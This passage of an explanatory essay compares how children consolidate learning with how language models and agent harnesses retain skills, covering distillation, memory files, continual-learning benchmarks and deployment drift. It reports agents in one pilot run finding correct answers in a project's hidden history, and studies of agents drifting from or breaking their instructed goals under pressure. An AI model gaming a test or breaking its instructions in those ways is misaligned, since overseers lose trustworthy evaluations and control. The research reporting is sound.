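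Other people usually bear the consequences of a child's mistakes. In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore-Exploit Tensions* (2020), Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood gives people time to explore before they have to provide for themselves. In the slot machine example, a child has most of their turns left and loses little by trying B. A model working for a customer is in nearly the opposite position, because it may have one task to finish and no second attempt, and the buttons it tries could delete files or spend money.

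Exploration by a model is also expensive for now. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers received around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, so a completed game cost roughly $20. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity needed to run a person's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Neither figure includes what the players learned beforehand. A typical attempt by a human tester lasted about seven minutes, but the tester could draw on years of play, much of it with buttons, boxes and objects that fall over, and Astra could draw on its training. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares two experienced learners on an unfamiliar game. A toddler, who is still acquiring that experience, would probably score close to zero.

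## What happens to a new skill after the episode ends

GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by the time it finishes playing. If a tester restarts the game with an empty context, the model has to discover the rules again, because playing did not change its weights. A child who learns a game usually remembers some of it the next day. This requires consolidation, which turns a recent, fragile memory into lasting knowledge that no longer depends on the original episode. Consolidation often fails in children, even for things they seemed to learn easily.

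### New words that children soon lose

If a two-year-old sees a cup, a shoe and an unfamiliar gadget and hears someone ask for "the dax", the child will usually pick the gadget, because it already knows names for the other two. Psychologists call this fast mapping. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast Mapping but Poor Retention by 24-Month-Old Infants*, found that two-year-olds were good at choosing the right object but remembered the new words poorly five minutes later. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* therefore treats fast mapping as only the first stage of learning a word.

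Young children remember new words better with help from an adult. *Mine, Mine, Mine*, a study of how ownership affects children's memory for words, cites earlier work in which two-year-olds remembered four new words if someone also named each object for them directly. With support such as repetition, three-year-olds have remembered fast-mapped words for up to a week.

An older experiment by Carey and Bartlett looks more encouraging. *Remembering New Words* reports that an adult asked three-year-olds to fetch the "chromium" one and not the red one, using "chromium" as an invented name for olive. A week or more later, eight of the 19 children could pick out the right colour from nine objects, compared with about two expected by guessing. But these children were older and had only one word to remember. They may also have chosen olive by elimination, as they could when first asked, because they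 knew the names of most of the other colours and not because they remembered the new word.

A toddler may forget a word soon after hearing it, but hearing it again can build on whatever remains from the first time. A model with fixed weights starts every conversation about a word from the same place, no matter how many it has already had.

### What changes during a nap

Sleep seems to affect what infants remember as well as how much. In *Naps Promote Abstraction in Language-Learning Infants*, Gómez, Bootzin and Nadel (2006) played an artificial language to 15-month-olds for 15 minutes at home and tested them four hours later. Each sentence had three made-up words, and the first determined the third whatever the second was, much as "is" predicts "-ing" in "is running" and "is sleeping".

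Infants who had stayed awake preferred the exact pairings they had heard before. *Learning and generalizing non-adjacent dependencies in 18-month-olds* explains that those who had napped instead preferred later sentences that were consistent with the first sentence of the test. They seem to have remembered the general pattern, that the first word predicts the third, but forgotten which words went together. *Advancing Our Understanding of the Link between Statistical Learning and Language Acquisition* describes a follow-up in which infants had forgotten the particular sentences a day later, and only those who had napped soon after hearing them still knew the pattern.

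Naps may help infants remember new words because a sleeping infant hears no new speech to interfere with the memory. Friedrich, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization of word meanings during infant sleep*, provide some evidence that sleep does more than prevent interference. They taught infants of 9 to 16 months names for individual objects and for categories of objects, and measured the brain's electrical responses to the words. At first, the infants had learned only the names of individual objects. About an hour and a half later, those who had napped remembered these names and could also apply the category names to new objects. Those who had stayed awake could do neither. Reduced interference would explain why the infants who napped remembered more, but not why they could now apply the category names, which they hadn't learned before the nap.

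Sleep isn't always necessary, however. *Memory for nonadjacent dependencies in the first year of life* reports that infants aged six to eight months remembered a similar grammatical pattern and applied it to new verbs without sleeping, although a nap changed how their brains later responded to it.

Keeping the gist of an experience can also introduce errors. Adults who study a list such as "banana, ripe, berry, juice, basket, citrus" often remember seeing "fruit", which was not on it. According to *The Effect of Sleep on Children's Word Retention and Generalization*, sleep makes such false memories more common.

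### Why a brain might need two memories

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the hippocampus records individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. On this account, the hippocampus replays recent experiences during sleep and quiet rest, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them alongside older knowledge.

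The cortex has to learn slowly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses much of what it learned before. McClelland and colleagues showed this in a small network that had learned facts about several plants and animals. When they trained it only on penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly, it lost some of what it had learned about other animals. It learned about penguins more slowly when the training also included the earlier examples, but it kept what it had learned before.

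A much simpler network shows why. Suppose it predicts whether a bird can fly (1 for yes, 0 for no) by adding a weight shared by all birds to a weight for the species. After it learns about robins, the shared weight is 1 and the robin weight is 0, so it predicts that penguins fly too. If it then trains only on penguins, gradient descent divides the correction equally between the shared weight and the penguin weight.

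| Training | Shared weight | Robin weight | Penguin weight | Robin | Penguin | Unknown bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about penguins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penguins alone | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Penguins mixed with robins | 2/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Penguins, with only the penguin weight free to change | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After training on penguins alone, the network gives robins only about a 50% chance of being able to fly, although nothing in the training data was evidence against it. Mixing a flying species into the training avoids this. It also slightly lowers the network's estimate that an unknown bird can fly, which is reasonable because penguins can't. With eight flying species in the mixture instead of one, the shared weight would settle at 0.9. Freezing the old weights preserves everything the network had learned, but then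 training on penguins doesn't change its predictions about birds in general.

### Children with early damage to the hippocampus

Vargha-Khadem and colleagues studied three young people with early hippocampal damage whose language and general knowledge were close to normal. This suggests that not all lasting knowledge has to pass through the hippocampus.

The theory of two learning systems can partly accommodate this. The cortex can learn by itself if an experience recurs often enough, and children meet the same words and facts again and again. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the areas of cortex next to the hippocampus can store facts even when the person has no memory of learning them. The damage to the hippocampus was also incomplete, so the remaining tissue may have helped.

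Some researchers have proposed that fast mapping stores new words directly in the cortex. *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* casts doubt on whether adults can do this. It notes that infants build their vocabulary while the hippocampus is still developing rapidly, so findings in adults may not apply to infants.

### How far the comparison with amnesia goes

An ordinary language model has rough counterparts of both memories. It can refer back to anything in its context, and its weights hold what it learned in training, but nothing moves from the context into the weights. *Nested Learning* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use the same comparison to motivate a method for consolidating what a model learns.

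After an episode ends, a model resembles a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories of events, but the model loses more. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient with this condition, lost most of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953. He still learned to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved from one day to the next without remembering that he had practised. A model that practises something in its context keeps neither the memory nor the skill once the episode ends.

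A model is better off than Molaison in other respects. He forgot most things soon after his attention moved on, whereas a model can still refer to text from much earlier in its context. Showing the model the same text again also restores what it had learned from it. The loss results from how developers run the model, which they can change.

### Training a model to do without the text

The most direct way to add consolidation is context distillation. It uses two copies of a model, a teacher that has some text in its context and a student that doesn't. Both answer the same question, and training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's. The usual measure of the mismatch is

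loss = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a possible answer, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the answers. Take the invented language in which plurals end in *-ta* or *-to*. Suppose that a teacher with the rule and examples in its context gives *pokto* a probability of 90% and *pokta* 10%, while the student gives each 50%. The loss is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

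and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The student copies the teacher's doubts as well as its answers. It also copies its mistakes, so if the teacher has misread the rule, distillation makes the misreading permanent.

Distillation needs questions, and most earlier methods required many. SIEVE, the method that Asawa and colleagues applied to Kalamang, needs the text and only three example questions. A model breaks the text into separate rules or facts, picks a few that belong together, and writes a question that requires them. It then checks which other rules the question also requires. The teacher gets only the rules relevant to the question, because it answers better without the rest. When Asawa and colleagues let a chat-trained model pick the rules, it kept choosing almost the same ones, so they used a model that had only been pretrained.

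One test of SIEVE was to calculate the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules. After training on thousands of invented questions, a model with 8 billion weights did about as well without the rules as the original model did with the rules in its context window, and sometimes better. The comparison on Kalamang was less fair to the original model, because the material was longer than its normal window and the researchers had to stretch its position signals. SIEVE can change every weight in the network, so in principle older skills are as vulnerable as the robin was.

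*Cartridges* avoids that risk by leaving the model's weights unchanged. As a transformer reads, it stores two lists of numbers for every token, which attention uses to find and retrieve information. This store grows with the text, and for a Llama model with 70 billion weights it takes up 84 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. A cartridge is a much smaller store in the same format. Its numbers come from training, and the model loads it in place of the text. Removing the cartridge returns the model to its original state, so it retains nothing from the text.

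The cartridge's usefulness depended heavily on its training material. A cartridge trained to predict the text itself memorised it perfectly in less than a hundredth of the usual space, but the model then did badly on questions that required more than recitation. It did much better when it first quizzed itself about the text and the cartridge learned from those conversations by distillation. Averaged over several tests, such cartridges matched ordinary in-context learning with 38.6 times less memory. In translation from Kalamang, the model scored 11 chrF points higher with a cartridge made from the full textbook (484,000 tokens with this model's tokenizer) than with the first 130,000 tokens in context. However, the cartridge only equalled a well-chosen selection from the book, so part of its advantage came from covering text that would not otherwise fit.

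SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to write its own study material. The model reads a passage and writes, for example, a list of things that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on this material and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the copy has improved, the original learns to write more material of that kind. In a comparison by Behrouz and colleagues, a model answered 31.9% of such questions correctly before any training on the passage, 33.4% after ordinary training and 46.7% with SEAL. Training on the passage therefore helped very little until the model had reworked it. Zweiger and colleagues also found that as the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

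### Google's Sleep method

Neuroscientists distinguish two kinds of consolidation. One strengthens a memory soon after learning, while the person is still awake, and the other reorganises it later through replay. *Nested Learning* concentrates on the first. Its design, called Hope, divides part of a model's weights into blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt to recent text but soon lose what they learned, while slow blocks retain information for longer.

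The Sleep method adds the second kind, in two stages. It begins shortly before a fast block is due for an update that could overwrite what it holds. The program calculates the update but doesn't apply it. The current model serves as the teacher, and the student is a copy with the update applied and a small set of new weights added to the next slower block. Both generate text, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities and to continue the teacher's sentences in the same way. Only the new weights change during this training, as in the last row of the table about birds. The program then applies the update to the model and clears the temporary weights that earlier rounds had added to the fast block.

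This stage uses only text that the model generates itself, so the model can lose any detail missing from that text. Each round also uses up some new weights. In practice, the researchers build spare weights into the model from the start and switch them on as needed.

The second stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, extends SEAL. The model writes study material about something it has recently read, using an additional, randomly chosen group of unrelated weights that is meant to produce unexpected connections. The program keeps the pieces likely to change the model most, along with a few random ones, and rewards those that improve a test copy of the model.

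On the questions about passages, the full method scored 48.9% and SEAL scored 46.7%. Without dreaming, the method scored 35.7%, so most of the gain on this test came from the self-written material rather than from the first stage. The method also beat SEAL on a set of visual puzzles, by 80% to 72.5%. But that test used eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected as solvable, with five attempts at each, so the 7.5-point difference amounts to three attempts out of 40.

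### Learning Kalamang and then Manchu

In the most relevant test of consolidation, a model learns two unfamiliar languages in turn. *Nested Learning* introduced the test by combining the Kalamang and Manchu materials, and Behrouz and colleagues repeated it using only the first stage of Sleep. In one condition, a model learned a single language and translated from it into English. In the other, it learned both in sequence before the researchers tested it on each.

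When learning a single language, all the versions of Hope did at least as well as ordinary in-context learning. When the languages were learned one after another, in-context learning dropped sharply, almost to the level of pretraining alone. The versions of Hope kept more of what they had learned, and did better with each added stage of consolidation. With three stages, the model nearly matched its single-language scores. A model trained conventionally on the languages lost so much that it did worse than in-context learning on at least one of them.

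Cartridges also showed forgetting, which is puzzling because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged and allows separate cartridges to be used together. Two cartridges, one for each language, should not overwrite each other. Training a single cartridge on one language and then the other might overwrite the first, so the result may be due more to that choice than to the method.

The sleep phase's contribution is also unclear, because *Nested Learning* had already reported nearly the same pattern for Hope without one. The best version in that paper had three additional levels of memory, but the later paper uses the same label for three stages of consolidation. Both papers show the scores only as points on a graph, and both come from the team that designed the method, much of the test and the comparisons. An independent test could show whether the advantage holds up.

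The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, which are very small by current standards. Small models have trouble using long contexts, which may be why they got worse at the first language when the second was added. A leading model could easily fit both grammar books into a million-token window, and might not show the same drop until the conversation ended. The test also covers only translation into English, where Gemini did as well with paired sentences and word lists as with the whole Kalamang grammar. A model could therefore score well by retaining vocabulary, so the result is better evidence that the models retained new words than that they retained a new grammar.

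### When storing a skill changes it

Consolidation changed what infants had learned, and it can do the same in models. A cartridge trained to predict a book memorized every word but had little ability to use what it had memorized. In the network that learned about birds, mixed training on penguins also changed its predictions for birds it had not been trained on. Such changes can be an improvement, because learning is more useful when it revises related beliefs.

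Other changes are harmful and easy to miss. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning by Jeonghye Kim and others, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* The teacher had extra information about the solutions, so it reasoned with few signs of doubt, and the student learned to do the same without that information. The student improved quickly on familiar kinds of problem, but scores on unfamiliar ones fell by as much as 40% across three models, apparently because expressing doubt had helped the models solve hard problems.

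A test given soon after training would have shown only the improvement. To find out whether a skill has survived consolidation, researchers need to test it on new cases after the context is gone. They also need to retest older skills that nobody meant to change.

### Models in use at the end of 2026

These methods remain mostly experimental. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed, with a fixed date after which they acquire no new knowledge. This description is informative because Google sells some of the most capable models and is working on this problem. A developer can train its next model on conversations with the current one, but one person's lesson is then a tiny part of a huge dataset and reaches that person months later, if at all.

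Companies keep the weights fixed partly because a single set serves millions of people. A change that helped one person could worsen an unrelated skill for everyone else and make it harder to know whether earlier safety tests still apply. Giving each customer a small set of added weights or a separate cartridge would reduce this problem, but companies would have to train, store and check many of them.

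The word "dreaming" can be misleading here, because it is also used for product features. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the same account of the hippocampus as Google's researchers. But according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), the company's definition of agent memory leaves out changes to the weights. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), dreaming is a scheduled process that looks through past sessions for patterns and tidies up the stored memories, which are files developers can read and export. Claude's weights stay the same, and the model must reread those memories each time it needs them.

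## Carrying experience forward in notes and memory files

An agent with fixed weights can carry experience from one episode to the next only if its harness saves text and later puts it back into the context window. Systems differ in what they save, who chooses it, and how much of it they put back.

### What the harness saves

The simplest method is to keep the full history of every task, action and result. The model loses nothing until the window fills, but it has more to read with each new task. With compaction, which OpenAI used for ARC-AGI-3, a summary replaces the older text when the window is nearly full. A searchable memory keeps many short entries outside the context and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. One such system, Mem0, extracts facts as the agent works and looks up the closest matches at each step. A skill file contains instructions, such as how to run a project's tests,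 and the agent can revise them after each task. A notepad is similar but shorter, and the model sees all of it at every step.

The model can also manage its own record. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes models that treat their whole context as a file and edit it freely. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure information, they were 11.4% more accurate than the best existing methods and used 21.5% less computation.

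### From a failed attempt to a later task

Suppose an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, in which electronics prices are in cents and all other prices are in dollars. It reports an average electronics price of $4,999, and the grader marks this wrong. The agent works out the cause and writes the note "Prices are in cents." When another question about electronics comes up, the harness puts the note in the context, and the agent divides by 100 without investigating.

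The lesson can go wrong at every stage. The agent might misjudge why it failed and write down a false rule. A summary might omit the note, or a search for "price" might miss it because the agent filed it under "units". This note also leaves out a condition, so the agent will give a price a hundred times too low when asked about musical instruments. Even a careful note can go out of date. If someone adds a column of updated prices and keeps the old one, the agent's usual query will still run but return the old prices.

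Saved notes can help agents do better on later attempts. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents attempted 97 tasks repeatedly, and some could save a checked rule after a failure. Those agents did no better than the others on the first trial, when their memories were empty, but they did better on later trials.

Most memory systems add notes without checking whether the old ones helped. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second agent to correct old notes that mislead the first. In the paper's illustration, an agent sorts 3, 7 and 4 from largest to smallest and notes that larger numbers go first. The note misleads the agent when the next task asks for the smallest first, so the second agent limits the note to descending order. The second agent may add only what the original episode supports, so it can't just copy the new answer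 into the old note.

### Continual Learning Bench

The database in this example comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether systems improve with experience. *Continual Learning Bench*, which is unrelated to Tencent's CL-bench, contains 301 problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share some hidden regularity that a model can't know from pretraining but can discover while working through them. Two or three experts reviewed each domain to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

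The researchers tested each system in two ways, with its accumulated experience and with a reset before every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

The division allows for how much room a system has to improve. In sales forecasting, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.431 with resets and 0.835 with its full history, out of a possible 1. Its gain was

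(0.835 − 0.431) / (1 − 0.431) ≈ 0.71

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history also had the best average gain across the six domains, 25.4%. With a notepad, it gained 18.2% on average. Applying the formula to the totals Asawa and colleagues report for each domain shows how each contributed to these averages.

| Domain | Problems | What a system can discover | Gain with full history | Gain with notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
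| Sales forecasting | 12 | How demand grows by product and city | 71% | 75% |
| Database questions | 40 | Table layouts and units | 25% | 11% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, even when silent | 24% | 23% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | How two software projects are organised | 23% | 8% |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which traits predict survival | 7% | 16% |
| Poker | 120 | Opponents' fixed habits | 3% | −25% |

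Nearly half of the 25.4% comes from sales forecasting. In that domain the system sees only one store's sales for the past year, because the fictional company deletes older records. A system with experience can save those records and build up several years of data. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more data rather than from learning to forecast. Without this domain, the average gain with the full history would be about 16%.

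Poker accounts for almost two thirds of the notepad's shortfall. Each opponent followed a fixed rule, such as calling every bet, so their habits were simple enough to write down. Perhaps the model wrote misleading notes after a few hands, or kept applying notes about one opponent to the next.

A large gain also doesn't guarantee a high final score. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 gained more with the notepad than with its full history, but its final score with the notepad was lower because it started from a lower score.

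Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice. With GPT-5.4, ACE gained 8.6% for $62.80 a run, while the full history gained 20.1% for $18.40. But Mem0 gained 20.2% with the same model for about the same price. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives slightly different scores and puts Mem0 ahead, 22.4% to 18.9%. Claude Code, a coding harness that uses compaction, gained 23.9% with Sonnet 4.6, close to the best result.

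### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

Conditions change partway through most of the domains. The poker opponent switches to another style, for instance, or the database gets new columns. Asawa and colleagues used these changes to divide the gain into two parts:

gain = stability + plasticity

Stability is what a system earns on the first problem after a change, when it has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is what it earns on the remaining problems, when it has also had feedback under the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, while systems with full histories and Claude Code generally had more plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both had almost no stability.

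The stability scores depend on very few problems. The database domain has two blocks of 20 questions, and there is no experience to reuse on the first question of the run, so the domain's stability score depends on a single question per run.

Asawa and colleagues report that models often held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback. Their detailed examples also show other problems, such as a model letting the latest result override what it had seen of the long-run trend. The model decided that it had overestimated New York's demand for a king-size bed, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580.

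Another model had notes on several earlier disease studies when it reached a new one. It had to assess 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on traits that the new study hadn't measured, so it needed evidence from the earlier studies. The model failed to identify the material it had as relevant. It decided that the definitions of those 28 groups "don't apply here" and gave the same three survival estimates for all of them.

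### Newer models and better notes

By late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. Xiao and colleagues tested three newer models on the same six domains, using both full histories and their method of revising notes.

| Model | Gain with full history | Gain with revised notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23.4% | 23.3% |
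| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 21.7% |

Xiao and colleagues found that well-kept notes can match a model's full history with about a third as many tokens. On MemoryArena, where the parts of a task depend on one another, Opus 4.8 gained 30.5% with revised notes and only 8.2% with its full history. GPT-5.5 gained 35.8% with either.

Memory also helped over longer periods. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models over 30 simulated workdays, and every memory set-up did better than the same harness without one. But adding a separate memory system did not reliably improve on the memory already built into the harness.

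### Knowledge, search or a second attempt

A system can improve over a series of tasks because it knows more, searches for answers more efficiently, or gets more feedback. Four studies from autumn 2026 help distinguish these causes.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, provide the clearest evidence about knowledge. Their agent repaired nine kinds of fault in programs and could write itself instructions of up to 360 characters. Its average score was 0.775 without any new instructions, 0.713 when it applied an instruction learned from one kind of fault to every program, and 0.816 when it used that instruction only for the kind of fault it came from. The model and the amount of text were the same in the last two cases, so the difference between them came from where the agent used the instruction.

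The researchers labelled the kinds of fault for the agent. In a later set of 27 runs, it scored 0.848 with these labels and 0.810 when a program inferred them instead. A stronger model did not clearly benefit from its own instructions, scoring 0.914 with them and 0.909 without. It may already have been able to make most of the repairs.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied search by giving five agents sequences of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each, and either preserving the session between problems or resetting it. Their search score is the quality of the best solution so far, averaged over the time allowed. An agent that goes from 0 to 80 points after five minutes and never improves scores 80 × 25/30 ≈ 67, while one that takes 15 minutes to get there scores 40.

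Keeping the session raised the search scores of all five agents, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, and the others changed by less than a point. The average lead of agents with experience shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time to about one point at the deadline. Experience mainly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner, and in some cases a better one. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of this first solution, they found that experience didn't make any of the agents improve faster afterwards. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the test with one agent, the search gain varied by up to 7 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

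Qin and colleagues gave fresh agents summary cards from related problems, cards from unrelated problems, or no cards, to separate the effect of knowledge from the other effects of a continuous session. Three of the four agents found better first solutions with related cards than with unrelated ones, but then took longer to find good solutions. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 eventually benefited about as much from unrelated cards as from related ones, so some of the benefit may have come from general advice about doing experiments.

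Both of these studies used problems designed to reward experience. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) instead ran up to 40 ordinary tasks in one session. The tasks involved fixing software or acting as an assistant on a simulated phone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as when they did each task separately, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average. All three wrote up to 60% less. In the software tasks, they opened fewer files because they were already familiar with the code.

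The agents also reused their mistakes. One wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts, but the script stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's files and was used in later tasks. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. This comparison is observational, so the tasks may have differed in other ways. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents discovered that they could look up the correct answers in a project's hidden history, and by the third task they solved everything. They never did this when the researchers reset them between tasks.

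Froger and colleagues also found that all three models did worse on the software tasks with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. But smaller windows meant more frequent summaries, which also caused losses. After each summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro's output rose from 29% to 46% of its usual level for two tasks, but it didn't solve more of them. It may have been working out again what the summary had left out.

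*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers the widest range of work, with 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of all levels when it could revise a failed attempt once after feedback. This measure is harsh because it counts levels an agent never reaches as failures. Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels and 66% to 85% of the later levels it reached. Across the 17 systems tested, the median gain from feedback and a second attempt together was 5.3 points. The study had no comparison with resets, so it doesn't show how much the agents benefited from remembering earlier levels.

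| Study | Comparison | Main result | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Instructions used everywhere or only for their own kind of fault | 0.713 and 0.816 | Knowledge used in the right place |
| Qin and colleagues | Continuous or reset research sessions | Search scores up 3.0 to 21.3 points | Mostly an earlier start |
| Froger and colleagues | One long session or separate ones | Two models steady, one down 5.9 points | Less effort, no gain in accuracy |
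| *Continual Learning Exam* | With or without feedback and a second attempt | Median gain of 5.3 points | Feedback and revision; memory not tested |

### Whether notes are enough

People also depend on writing. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory, because he always has it with him and trusts it as other people trust their recollections. By this standard, a model's memory files could count as its memory too.

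This argument works well for facts but less well for skills. The note "Electronics prices are in cents" is five words long, and any competent model can apply it. Another philosopher, Michael Polanyi, pointed out that cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall, but that learning this rule doesn't enable anyone to ride. He called knowledge like the cyclist's tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to state all of it.

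Using notes well is a tacit skill, and a model's tacit skills are in its weights. Froger and colleagues trained a small model in long sessions of phone-assistant tasks. Before training, it scored 20.2 points lower on software tasks when it did them in one long session than when it did them separately. After training, the gap was 6.0 points, although the training included no software tasks. The model also learned to test its work more often. Ordinary training on separate tasks didn't narrow the gap. So notes can be enough for many tasks, but only if the model has already learned when to rely on them.

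Rereading also has a cost. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) objects that tests such as Continual Learning Bench are too short to show how expensive a full history becomes. Suppose that each task adds 5,000 tokens and the agent reads the whole history once before each new task. Over 40 tasks it reads

5,000 × (0 + 1 + ... + 39) = 3.9 million tokens

and over 400 tasks about 400 million. A notes file of 2,000 tokens would take only 800,000 tokens over the same 400 tasks. Harnesses can lower the price by storing some of the computation, but the text still takes up room in the window. A cyclist doesn't have to review every previous ride before setting off.

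Small children can't write notes, and much of what they learn would be hard to write down. A toddler who has fallen hundreds of times walks more steadily but couldn't explain what changed. Experience also changes which sounds children can tell apart. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that babies in English-speaking homes could distinguish certain Hindi consonants at six to eight months, but most could no longer do so by their first birthday. The babies had become attuned to the sounds of their own language. Most adults remember nothing from before about age three, but they still speak the language they began to learn then.

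## Whether resets limit how far a deployed system drifts

A child who has become attuned to the sounds of one language can't go back to how they were before. A language model with fixed weights does go back at the end of every episode. This suggests that deployment drift, meaning change in a system's abilities or values while it is in use, can't get very far. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it.
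2. Whatever the model learns in its context disappears when the episode ends.
3. Every episode therefore begins with the same system that the developer tested before release.
4. So change can't build up from one episode to the next, as it does in a growing person.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the practice behind this argument, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. Outside testers therefore examine the same model that users will get, and developers can test each update before releasing it.

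The argument does not cover change during an episode. An agent can change a good deal before its first reset if that reset is days away.

| Premise | Chat session | Agent that runs for days | Agent with lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay fixed | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| What the model learns disappears | Yes, when the chat ends | Yes, but only after days | No, because the harness saves some of it |
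| The tested system is the one that runs | Yes, until the next version | At the start | Only while the memory is empty |
| Change can't build up | Yes, between chats | Only between episodes | No |

Many products now belong in the last column. *DriftGuard* (2026) calls persistent memory a standard component of agents in commercial use.

### Goals that slip during a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The instructions gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and every stock served only one of the two. The agent then received news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the other goal, though none of them told it to switch. The researchers compared its purchases with those it made without this pressure:

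drift = share invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that goes from 80% to 60% gets a drift score of 0.2, and negative scores count as zero. When the instructions only stated the goal, the models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was emissions. Also telling them it was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents had more difficulty pursuing one goal temporarily and then returning to their main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still managed this after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, although it was sometimes slow to sell its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

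To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, but it is consistent with the effect of prompt examples in other settings. An agent's history works like a set of such examples, and the agent may learn the wrong behaviour from them.

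Newer models drift much less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulation for 30 rounds, and every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. The paper used even more explicit instructions, so its results aren't directly comparable with the high scores above.

The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited its drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal across these tests. This is a realistic danger because agents often continue work that a cheaper model began. All the models tested now have successors, which may be more robust.

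An agent that drifts from its instructions may be moving towards values it acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when pressured to do so for the sake of a safety-related value, such as security. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy instead.

### Opinions that change with reading and debate

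In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled their context, and asked the same questions again. Some models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests with another model. Others read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched political topics themselves. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

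| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
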